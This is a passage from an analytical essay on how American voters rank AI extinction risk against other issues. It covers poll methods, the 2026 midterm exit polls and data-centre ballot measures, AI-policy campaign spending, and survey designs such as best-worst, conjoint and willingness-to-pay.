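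An experiment could better separate fear of the technology from distrust of its developers. A pollster could describe the same powerful AI system to everyone, but tell a random half that a private company was building it and the rest that an independently inspected public laboratory was. If concern about extinction were much lower in the second group, much of it would depend on who was in charge. If concern were about the same in both groups, people would either be worried about the technology itself or trust public laboratories no more than companies.

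## Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

People can fear extinction from AI, rather than just dislike AI, and still consider it a very low priority. Pollsters can measure this by asking people to choose between AI and other issues. In 2026, between 1% and 6% of American voters named AI as their top issue or one of their top two, depending on the poll, but 44% called it very important to their vote. Most of that gap comes from how pollsters ask the question.

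### How pollsters measure priority

Every month, the polling company Gallup telephones a random sample of US adults and asks what they think is the most important problem facing the country. People answer in their own words, and some name more than one problem, so the July answers in Gallup (2026) add up to 133%. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), based on answers from 107 countries, reports that day-to-day experiences and perceptions shape national concerns more than external indicators alone. People are therefore more likely to name a problem they face now, such as expensive groceries, than a disaster that has never happened.

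Issues with a committed following, even a small one, do best when people can choose only one or two from a list. AP-NORC has asked people to write down up to five problems, which leaves room for lesser concerns as long as people think of them.

When people rate the importance of each issue separately, they don't have to choose between them. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives the share of registered voters who called each of 16 issues very important to their vote. The shares add up to 823%, so the average voter said this of about eight issues. Such ratings show which issues people regard as serious, but not which ones they would prioritize over the others.

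Best-worst choices avoid that problem. The pollster shows four issues at a time, asks which matters most and which matters least, and then repeats the question with other sets of four. Each answer settles five of the six comparisons within the set, leaving open only the order of the middle two. An issue's score is the number of times people chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important. The method ranks long lists well, including the issues in the middle. But the scores are purely relative, so even people who cared about nothing on the list would produce a ranking.

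Most people can consider an issue very important even if nobody ranks it first. Suppose five voters rate four issues from 0 to 10, and a rating of 7 or more means "very important".

| Voter | Living costs | Health care | Immigration | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Carla | 9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Dev | 9 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Eve | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

Four of the five voters say AI is very important, and only Dev says the same of immigration. But Dev ranks immigration first and nobody ranks AI in their top two, so a poll asking for the top two issues would report 20% for immigration and 0% for AI. Best-worst choices put AI ahead again. Dev picks immigration as the most important of the four issues, but Ann, Ben and Carla pick it as the least important, so it scores −2. AI scores −1 because nobody picks it as most important and only Eve picks it as least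 important.

### AI's position in the polls

In late April 2026, Public Opinion Strategies surveyed 1,000 registered voters for CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site. AI ranked just above cryptocurrency, which came last, according to bestinfocrypto's *Just 1% of Voters Rank Crypto as Top Priority for 2026 Midterms* (2026). The survey's figures are for the "single most" important issue (tradebytes, 2026).

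In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest, from a list of 16 in random order. The interviews took place from 11 to 14 June, about ten days after The Argument finished polling 3,008 registered voters.

Two polls used open questions. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 1,146 adults listed up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. In Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), registered voters named the one issue they would most like to hear local candidates for Congress talk about. Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026) gives the number of voters as 2,779.

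The table sets these results beside Pew's importance ratings. It includes climate change for comparison, and dashes mark figures missing from the published accounts.

| Poll | What respondents did | AI | Climate or environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July 2026 | Named the most important problem | under 1% | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Named one issue for candidates to discuss | under 4% | under 4% |
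| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Named up to five problems | 13% or less | 12% |
| CoinDesk, April 2026 | Chose the single most important issue | 2% | – |
| Puck, June 2026 | Chose the biggest issue | 1% | 1% |
| Puck, June 2026 | Chose the two biggest issues | 4% | 6% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Gave their top two issues | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2026 | Rated importance to their vote | 44% | 41% |

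Some of the entries are only upper limits. AP-NORC published its ten most common answers, the lowest of which was taxes at 13%, and AI was not among them. Pew listed only answers that at least 4% of voters gave. Gallup has no category for AI, and the nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's coders may have put answers about AI taking jobs under unemployment instead, but there can't have been many, since unemployment had only 1% in July.

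Puck's 4% and The Argument's 6% could differ by chance, since Puck's margin of error is 3.7 points. Both are far below the 46% of Puck's respondents who put the cost of living in their top two issues. In the same poll, 43% thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, so at least 39% of respondents held that view but chose two other issues.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from early 2026, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues. Blue Rose, which tests political messages for Democrats, also reports that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. The slide doesn't give the method, but best-worst choices would suit a list of 39 issues, which is too long to order sensibly in one go. The two findings are compatible because an issue that starts near the bottom can rise a lot without getting near the top.

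Most of these polls came before the incidents of summer 2026. Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* question covers the period since, and its technology category was still at 1% or less in September. By then, 34% of the Existential Risk Observatory's American respondents named AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction. The samples are very different, but the news seems to have changed what people associate with extinction much more than what they consider the country's main problem.

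Other autumn polls let people give several issues a high priority, and AI did better in them. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that about four in ten registered voters told AP-NORC that new laws regulating AI should be a high priority for the next Congress. Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters' Priorities* dates that survey to 8–12 October and reports that 80% gave high priority to lowering living costs and 68% to ending the war with Iran. In Pew's ratings, AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and Democratic voters (54%) were more likely than Republican voters (34%) to call it very important.

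AI's highest ranking came in a September Emerson poll, where AI regulation placed directly after immigration and petrol prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. The article gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell whether voters cared more about AI in September or just chose from a different list of issues. On the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) still described the economy and living costs as well ahead of AI.

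### Expecting extinction and ranking other issues higher

The Argument's poll asked the same voters about extinction and about their top issues, so unlike the figures above, it shows how people who fear extinction rank AI. It found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely and 6% had AI in their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not have AI in their top two, only about 2% of voters did both.

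| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 in 27) ranked AI among their top two priorities, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73).

Rounding makes this comparison very uncertain. The 2% overlap is the difference between 27% and 25%, each of which could be off by half a point, so the overlap could be as low as 1% or as high as 3%. If it was 1%, about 4% of people who thought extinction was likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 7% of everyone else. If it was 3%, the figures were about 11% and 3%. People who thought extinction was likely may therefore have been half as likely as everyone else to prioritise AI, or three times as likely. Chance adds to the uncertainty, because 2% of this sample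 is only about 60 people. The Argument could settle the rounding question by publishing the number of people in each cell.

Regardless of rounding, about nine in ten of the people who thought extinction likely gave two other issues as their priorities. Careless answers alone don't explain this. Suppose half of the 27% clicked "likely" without meaning it, and ranked AI as rarely as everyone else did. Then about 9% of the other half must have ranked it to produce the overall 7%.

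If the gap really is about 7% to 5%, expecting extinction barely predicts whether a voter treats AI as a priority. It would also mean that two thirds of the voters who prioritise AI don't think extinction is likely. They are presumably concerned about jobs, schools or data centres, so a rise in AI's ranking would not by itself show that fear of catastrophe had grown.

The Argument's headline, that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity and "don't care", is overstated, because the 25% includes anyone who would have ranked AI third, after concerns such as rent and medical bills.

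### What a low rank says about the worry

It is odd to think that AI will probably kill everyone and yet care more about the price of petrol. The simplest explanation is that most people don't hold that belief as firmly as they believe in their electricity bills, because if they did, they would surely mention it. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

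Everyday worry about AI was also low in Elsey and Moss's April 2023 poll. They suspected that people who call themselves "concerned" about extinction might mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious, so they asked separately how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. They estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, so everyday worry about extinction must have been even rarer. Worry has probably risen in the more than three years since the poll. People can also take a danger seriously without worrying about it every day, as most people who wear seat belts do with car crashes.

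The high importance ratings are weak evidence against this view. In the CoinDesk survey, 40% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who shared their views on cryptocurrency, but only 27% had ever invested in it, traded it or used it, and 1% named it as their top issue. People evidently find it easy to say that an issue will affect their vote, and some of the 44% who called AI very important may have answered just as easily. Exit polls and voting experiments are a better guide to which issues affect how people vote.

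One reply is that AI can rise in a ranking only if another issue falls. In March 2026, Blue Rose found that 79% of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses due to AI, and 56% that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. Losing a job is a concrete and immediate worry, yet AI ranked 29th in the same firm's polling. A low rank for AI is therefore poor evidence about fear of extinction in particular.

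Abortion is an even clearer example of how people can hold a strong view for years without naming the subject when pollsters ask about priorities. AP-NORC reports that only 2% of Americans named it as a problem for the government to address in 2020, though few people would have called opinions on abortion shallow. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, mentions rose, reaching 16% in December 2024 before falling to 4% a year later. Jain draws the same comparison, recalling that before the ruling, polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans.

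A different reply is that people leave out dangers that seem distant or beyond anyone's control, however much they fear them. Nuclear war is a good test, because it is the most commonly named cause of extinction in most of the polls that ask about causes. Gallup has no separate category for nuclear war. In July, 2% of answers fell into the closest category, which combines war in general with fear of war, although the United States had been fighting Iran that year. Puck's list did not include war, and 4% chose national security as the biggest issue. Low priority is therefore normal for a catastrophe that most people accept as possible, including one caused by AI. But the comparison does not show that either fear is deep, because fear of nuclear war may be just as shallow.

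Voters name problems as priorities even when they doubt the government will solve them. When AP-NORC asked an open-ended question about what the government should work on, 44% of respondents named immigration and 71% named something economic, though just 11% were extremely or very confident that the government would make progress on the country's problems.

A more plausible explanation for AI's low ranking is that many voters don't side with either party on it. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. At most 27% agreed with neither on economic policy, where 37% agreed with the Democrats and 36% with the Republicans. A voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI has little reason to make it her main issue. Still, about four in ten voters want Congress to give AI laws a high priority.

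Climate change is the best comparison, because pollsters include it in their lists and the parties differ sharply on it. Overall, it ranks about as low as AI. It was the biggest issue for 1% of Puck's respondents. In October it came last of the 11 issues in a Gallup survey of registered voters, with 29% calling it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in that survey. So having a party to vote for is not enough to make a long-term danger a top priority for voters.

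Climate change can also fall in rank when other issues become more pressing, even if people fear it as much as before. In AP-NORC's open question, the share of Democrats who named the environment fell from 36% in December 2024 to 22% a year later, while the share who named their personal finances or the cost of living rose from 6% to 21%. Growing concern about bills is a much more likely explanation than many Democrats deciding the climate was safer.

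But although climate change also ranks low overall, one group of people does treat it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, the people who thought extinction from AI was likely hardly differed from everyone else in how they ranked AI, which counts against the worry about extinction being deep. Democrats were more than four times as likely as Republicans to name the environment in AP-NORC's survey (22% to 5%), and in Pew's ratings 66% of Democratic voters called climate policy very important, compared with 15% of Republican voters. Party is only a rough stand-in for how dangerous people think climate change is, and naming an issue among five problems, as in AP-NORC's survey, is easier than putting it in the top two, as in The Argument's. Even so, climate change also faces a crowded list of issues, a distant date and a distrusted government, and concern about it still shows up clearly among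 the people most likely to feel it.

That result might still be explained by people who think extinction likely seeing AI as further off or harder to stop than climate change. A pollster could check by asking them when they expect extinction and whether any government could prevent it. If those who expected it soon and thought it preventable ranked AI no higher than the others did, it would be hard to argue that their fear was deep and that the ranking question had simply failed to measure it.

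## Votes, trade-offs and costs

Survey respondents can name AI as a top issue without giving anything up, but people who vote for the candidate with the best AI policy may have to accept a policy they oppose on taxes or abortion. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, for Congress and many state offices, were the first national elections since that summer's incidents with AI agents. Democrats won the vote for the House of Representatives by about 13 points, according to Strength In Numbers' *Why it matters that 2026 wasn't all turnout* (2026). AI featured in many campaigns, mostly through arguments over data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI systems.

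### What voters told the exit polls

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC News's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the combined share at over half. This looks like a far bigger AI vote than one would expect from the 1% to 6% who named AI as a top issue earlier in the year.

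But voters in the exit polls could call any number of issues crucial. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* reports that in the CNN Voter Poll, conducted by SSRS, 62% of people who voted Democratic in House races called government corruption crucial, 59% the cost of living, 28% immigration enforcement and fewer than 30% AI data centres. When an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue, only 3% chose AI data centres, according to Reason. CNN's poll could not produce a comparable figure because its list of top issues did not include AI.

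Even as a rating, 23% is high for an issue that had barely existed in national politics a year earlier. Democratic voters were about as likely to call data centres crucial as they were to call immigration enforcement crucial. The result is good evidence that many voters cared about data centres, but fear of catastrophe is only one possible reason.

The exit polls also asked about AI's overall effect on society, and CBS News found that most voters expected more harm than good. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, from NDTV Profit, puts the NBC figure at two thirds, which may be too high. In the CNN poll, 65% of Democratic voters said AI would mostly hurt society, so about 70% of other voters would have to agree for the total to reach two thirds. That would make Republicans more pessimistic than Democrats, although they were less hostile to data centres. "Harm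 to society" also includes lost jobs and fake videos as well as extinction.

### Why people oppose data centres

In August 2026, a team of survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and had them explain their views in their own words. Their article, which Talking Points Memo republished, reports that 65% opposed building one in their community. Environmental damage, such as drained local water supplies, came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

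People afraid of catastrophe are most likely to be in that last group. One member wanted AI better regulated and "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, but may have been thinking of human survival or just of software that makes mistakes. Some people who gave water as their reason may also have feared catastrophe without mentioning it.

Data centres became an election issue through household electricity bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes the state elections of November 2025, in which Georgia Democrats ousted two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities. Georgia Power had raised its charges six times in two years, and one voter near Atlanta said she mainly wanted affordable prices. *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reports that by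 June 2026 companies were building more than 200 data centres in dozens of competitive House districts. Opponents there objected to electricity bills, water use, the loss of farmland and the influence of the technology industry.

Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI. In comments on the election results quoted by Nazzaro and Frazin, he said that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods, along with rising energy prices and "Big Tech oligarchs". He did not mention extinction, despite his group's focus on advanced AI.

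Voters in some places also decided directly on data centres. Talking Points Memo reports that 40 of 41 measures passed, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Reason also counts 41 measures but says opponents of data centres lost two of them, while NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. The lists evidently differ a little. Talking Points Memo's count includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, which is only indirectly connected with AI.

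On any count, opponents of data centres won almost everywhere they could force a vote. But PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that data-centre regulation was not on most ballots. The places that held votes were probably those with the fiercest disputes. A local ban is a poor way to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the company can build in the next county and train the same system there. It works much better against noise and pressure on the local water supply.

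CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Some of the opposition therefore probably reflects dislike of AI itself, but the exit-poll results don't separate that dislike from fear of extinction.

### How much of the vote was about party

People who opposed data centres were much more likely to vote Democratic, based on a rough estimate from three figures. Democrats won about 56% of the House vote, 88% of their voters in the CNN poll would oppose a local data centre, and 76% of all voters in NBC's poll would oppose one.

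| | Voted Democratic | Voted otherwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would oppose a local data centre | 49% | 27% | 76% |
| Would not | 7% | 17% | 24% |
| Total | 56% | 44% | 100% |

On these figures, about 65% of opponents voted Democratic, compared with 28% of everyone else. Voters who called data centres crucial probably also leaned Democratic. If "fewer than 30%" of Democratic voters means between 25% and 29%, Democrats won between 61% and 71% of that group.

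In the August survey, opponents of a local data centre favoured the Democratic House candidate over the Republican by 48% to 25%. Party loyalty alone could produce much of this gap. The survey found that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. If the sample was 35% Democrats, 33% independents and 32% Republicans, which would match the 65% opposition overall, Democrats would make up 41% of opponents and Republicans 25%. If every partisan planned to vote for their own party, opponents would therefore split 41% to 25% before counting independents.

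The researchers therefore took party, ideology and demographic characteristics into account, in effect comparing Democrats with similar Democrats and Republicans with similar Republicans. Opposition to data centres was still associated with an intention to vote for Democratic House and Senate candidates. The article doesn't give the size of the remaining association, and it can't show whether the opposition or the voting intention came first. President Trump had praised data centres and said that people who did not want one could live in "squalor", so some voters may have turned against data centres because they had already turned against him. The researchers say only that Republicans' ties to the AI industry "may have contributed" to their defeat.

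Other evidence is mixed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The poll was conducted for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an obvious interest in that finding. Reason, which favours data centres, notes that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This is not strong evidence either, because the candidates who ran those ads may have been the ones in difficult districts who needed a new issue.

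Many voters also had no clear choice on the issue. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development but then announced a halt to new data-centre permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called that a pause in name only and promised a moratorium. She won, but a Texan who hated data centres could have had reason to vote for either candidate. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and the economy, immigration and the war with Iran all counted against his party.

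Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll did not want a data centre nearby, and most of those who objected voted Republican anyway. They are the best test of whether opposition to data centres outweighs something else a voter wants. If a building that people expect to raise their own bills rarely changes their vote, the prospect of an AI catastrophe at some unknown date is unlikely to change many votes.

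A survey could test directly whether fear of AI catastrophe changes votes by asking voters how likely they think extinction is, then comparing the choices of people in the same party who voted the same way two years earlier. A stronger test would interview the same people in spring and again after the election. If those whose fear had grown were also more likely to have switched to a candidate who wanted strict rules on AI, that would be some evidence that the fear moved votes.

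### Races with AI money in them

Two networks of political committees made AI regulation their main cause. Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei back Public First, which wants stricter rules. Leading the Future wants lighter rules, and its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided.

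Those success rates, 59% and 85%, are weak evidence about voters, because Leading the Future funded many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the first twelve called. But most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, and much of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry.

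The race in Colorado's 8th District looks most like a win for AI regulation. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had helped write the state's AI law, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign. White reports that Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans and that another committee focused on AI regulation had put $977,000 behind Rutinel in the primary. But Colorado's law mainly concerns discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so voters who chose Rutinel for that law were not necessarily thinking about catastrophe. The national swing to the Democrats might have been enough on its own to elect him.

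Primaries are more informative in one respect, because all the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Alex Bores, who had designed New York State's law on the most powerful AI systems, ran for a Democratic nomination in Manhattan. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future contributed $8 million towards defeating him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost. One primary proves little, since voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates, and a committee that cares about AI may run advertisements about something else if those work better. Still, the loss is some evidence that fear of AI catastrophe cannot win an election by itself, because the circumstances were favourable.

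General elections offered few such tests because, Miller and colleagues report, both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries. Some politicians backed by one side also took positions closer to the other's. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he then endorsed state AI regulation that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

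In his election-night victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff said that technology titans were building bunkers while warning that their own creation risked human extinction. He evidently thought the subject was safe to raise before a large audience. But his line also invites people to resent billionaires, so applause for it would be hard to interpret.

### Hypothetical candidates

Campaign groups often test whether AI policy affects votes by asking people if they would be more or less likely to support a candidate who, for instance, favours strict AI safety rules. A large share usually say "more likely", but most of them would vote as they had already planned. Many use the answer to express approval of the policy. A committed Democrat can truthfully say that a good policy makes her more likely to vote for the Democrat, though she was already certain to.

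Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 400 are certain to vote Democratic, 400 are certain to vote Republican and 200 are undecided. In each group, 60% say they would be more likely to support a candidate who favours strict AI rules. A campaign group could use that 60% as its headline, but 480 of those 600 people have already decided how to vote. If the policy makes each of the other 120 five percentage points more likely to vote for the candidate, the candidate gains six votes, or 0.6% of the electorate.

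The question also leaves out everything else the voter will know about the candidate, including their party, and any opponent's argument that the rules would eliminate jobs. It tells every respondent about the AI policy, which many real voters will never hear about. The CoinDesk survey asked a question of this kind, and 40% said that a candidate's views on cryptocurrency would affect their vote.

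A conjoint experiment removes some of these problems. The researcher shows each person several pairs of invented candidates, whose party, age, tax policy and AI policy vary at random, and asks which candidate in each pair they would vote for. Because the AI policy is random, candidates who favour strict AI rules are no more likely than the others to be Democrats or to promise lower taxes. If people choose them more or less often, the difference must therefore come from the AI policy or from chance.

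Suppose, hypothetically, that people choose candidates who would halt the development of powerful AI 52% of the time and candidates who would leave it alone 48% of the time. The effect of the AI policy is then four percentage points. If people choose candidates from their own party 65% of the time and from the other party 35% of the time, the effect of party is 30 points. A four-point effect could decide a close race, but it is far smaller than readers might infer from a headline of "60% more likely".

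This average can hide disagreement. If 10% of people always choose the candidate who would halt AI, while everyone else is five points less likely to choose that candidate, the average effect is 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 5 = 5.5 points in favour of a halt. This would look like modest general support, even though nine out of ten people leaned the other way. Researchers therefore need to report how the effect differs between groups.

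The most useful comparison for AI catastrophe would be between people who had earlier said that extinction was likely and people who had said it was not. The experiment should also vary the candidate's reason for wanting strict rules, such as human extinction, jobs or electricity bills. If the policy gained as many votes whichever reason was given, we could not attribute its popularity to worry about extinction in particular. The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, because the experiment's candidates are invented and respondents read about their AI policies with some care.

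### Support for slowing down AI

Far more people support restrictions on AI than base their vote on them. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. When people chose among four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

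In the same poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. For them, slower development may be a benefit, so agreeing to a question with the words "even if" may not mean that they accepted a cost.

The poll does contain some evidence that people were willing to sacrifice something. The 34% who expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives stood to lose from a slowdown. Only 14% of all respondents did not support the standards, so even if all of them belonged to this group, about 59% of the group (20 of the 34 points) still supported standards that might slow AI down. By the same reasoning, at least about a third of the group (11 of the 34 points) wanted companies to slow down or stop.

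Accepting slower AI development was still a small sacrifice, since the question did not specify how much slower it would be. A person who likes her chatbot could support a month's delay for a safety test but object to a ten-year delay. The option of stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety is also milder than a plain "stop", because respondents may take it to mean a short pause followed by an inspection.

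Support for stopping does not closely match fear for human survival either. Among Americans, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, but only 73% were at least somewhat concerned about survival, so at least 4% wanted a slowdown or stop without being even somewhat concerned. And while 38% were very concerned about survival, at least 8% of Americans were very concerned but did not choose to stop. Some of them may have thought slowing down was enough or that stopping was impossible.

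### Support when the cost is personal

Pollsters need to name a loss that most respondents would mind. A medical delay would work well, because most adults in the Annenberg survey expected AI to help medical research. A pollster could ask whether people would support a ten-year halt to more powerful AI if it meant waiting several years longer for new cancer treatments. The question could instead mention an extra tax, higher prices, or the loss of a free AI service that the respondent uses every week.

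In CBS News polling earlier in 2026, more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt it, so some of those who voted for bans on data centres were probably accepting a loss of revenue for their town. But many expected a ban to protect their water and keep their bills down, so they may have felt that they would gain overall. Restrictions on AI to prevent extinction would not bring such immediate benefits.

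Washington State reliably votes Democratic, but its voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, both of which would have raised the price of fuel. Some voters who cared about the climate disliked the details of the proposals, and others no doubt thought that one state could make little difference. Even so, the votes are a reason to expect support for AI restrictions to fall once people have to give something up for them, though they can't be used to predict how far.

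"Falling behind China" is a more complicated trade-off, because a person may withdraw her support for a slowdown for different reasons when the question mentions China. She may want America to be richer or stronger. Or she may think that a slowdown in America won't prevent extinction if China carries on, in which case she is as afraid as before but no longer thinks the slowdown would work. To separate these reasons, a pollster could ask half the sample about a slowdown by the United States alone and the other half about one that China had also agreed to and inspectors could verify.

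Economists have a standard method for putting a figure on such attitudes, a willingness-to-pay survey. For AI catastrophe, it might describe a law that would pay for independent inspections and delay the most powerful systems, and then ask people to vote on it as if in a referendum. Each person would see only one price, chosen at random, for the monthly tax her household would pay if the law passed. The results might look like this invented set:

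| Monthly cost to the household | Would vote yes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
| $5 | 62% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 27% |
| $100 | 15% |

Support would drop to half the public at a price between $5 and $20, or about $15 if it falls evenly between those two prices. The fall from 85% when the law is free to 62% at $5 would show how many people supported it only because it was free. The survey should also include one absurd price, such as $5,000 a month. People who still vote yes at that price are probably not reading the question or agree with everything, so their share estimates how much careless and habitual agreement to allow for in the other results.

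The survey should also vary the harm at random, because prices alone would not show what people thought they were paying to prevent. Some respondents would be told that the law prevents job losses, others that it prevents a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and others that it prevents extinction. If all three groups would pay about $15, their answers would reflect a general wish to restrain AI. If people would pay much more to prevent extinction than to prevent job losses, that would be good evidence of a separate fear. The survey should also vary how much the law reduces the risk, since people who understand the question should be willing to pay more for a large reduction than for a tiny one.

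Willingness to pay could also help to interpret the very different estimates of the chance of extinction. When US government departments decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million, a figure based largely on the extra pay that people accept for slightly riskier jobs. Suppose a law would halve the risk of extinction from AI, and that the risk is spread evenly over 75 years. The yearly value of the law to one person, counting only her own life, is then

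value = ½ × (chance of extinction ÷ 75) × $10 million

| Estimated chance of extinction by 2100 | Value of the law to one person, per year |
|---|---|
| 15% (median of US adults, Rethink Priorities) | $10,000 |
| 2% (median of college graduates, percentages) | about $1,300 |
| 1 in 30 million (median of college graduates, odds) | about a fifth of a cent |

Answers are unlikely to match these amounts closely, because few households could spare $10,000 a year, the risk may be greater in later decades than now, and most people also care about their children's lives. But the gap between the last two rows is so wide that even a rough survey could help distinguish them. Graduates who would pay $200 a year to halve the risk are very unlikely to believe that it is 1 in 30 million, unless they are paying for something else, such as fewer job losses. Those who would pay nothing may think the risk is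 negligible or doubt that the law would work, so the survey would also have to ask about their confidence in the law.

People give away hypothetical money more readily than their own. A researcher could give each participant a $10 bonus and let them keep it or donate any part of it to one of several causes, including an organisation that works to prevent AI catastrophe and one that helps workers who lose their jobs to AI. The sums would be small, and some people would give to look generous. But participants who had said they were very concerned about human survival would at least have to decide whether to put a few dollars towards it, give them to another cause or keep them.

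## Change over time and under argument

Repeated polls show whether the public as a whole has become more worried about an AI catastrophe. But most of them question different people each time, so they can't show how many individuals have changed their minds.

### Steady percentages and steady people

In this invented example, a pollster asks the same 600 people in spring and again in autumn whether AI could end humanity.

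| | Yes in autumn | No in autumn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in spring | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| No in spring | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 600 |

Half say yes both times, so a newspaper would report that opinion had not moved. Yet 200 of the 600, a third, switched sides.

Researchers measure this kind of stability with the test-retest correlation, which compares the same people's answers on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly both times, it works out as

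r = 1 − 2 × (share who switch)

which is about 0.33 in the example.

If a third of people switch answers between polls, many more than a third may lack a settled view, because people who guess will give the same answer twice about half the time. Suppose some of the 600 respondents guess and the rest never change their answers. Then 200 switches imply about 400 guessers, which leaves only a third of the sample with a settled view. The overall result can still stay the same from year to year, because switches in one direction roughly offset switches in the other.

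A low correlation can also mean that people had good reasons to change their minds. Worry can change even when the correlation is high, because if everybody became more worried by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 US adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The test-retest correlation was 0.64 for their views on how AI would affect the country over ten years, 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month, and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it. Opinions on AI's effects were therefore about as stable as people's reports of their own AI use, which is fairly stable for a subject that many have only recently started to think about. The 0.64 slightly overstates this stability, though, because it covers only the 1,089 people who gave an opinion both times.

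If everyone in the panel either guessed or never changed, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that 36% were guessing. The real share is probably lower, because the question had five answers and someone who moves from "somewhat negative" to "very negative" lowers the correlation without changing sides.

Annenberg did not ask about extinction. Kestin and Soares asked the same people about it twice at their Harvard event, but only about an hour apart and with a talk on the subject in between. Answers about extinction are probably less stable than answers about AI's general effects, since fewer people have had reason to think about extinction. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking a panel about extinction twice, several months apart.

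### The trend before summer 2026

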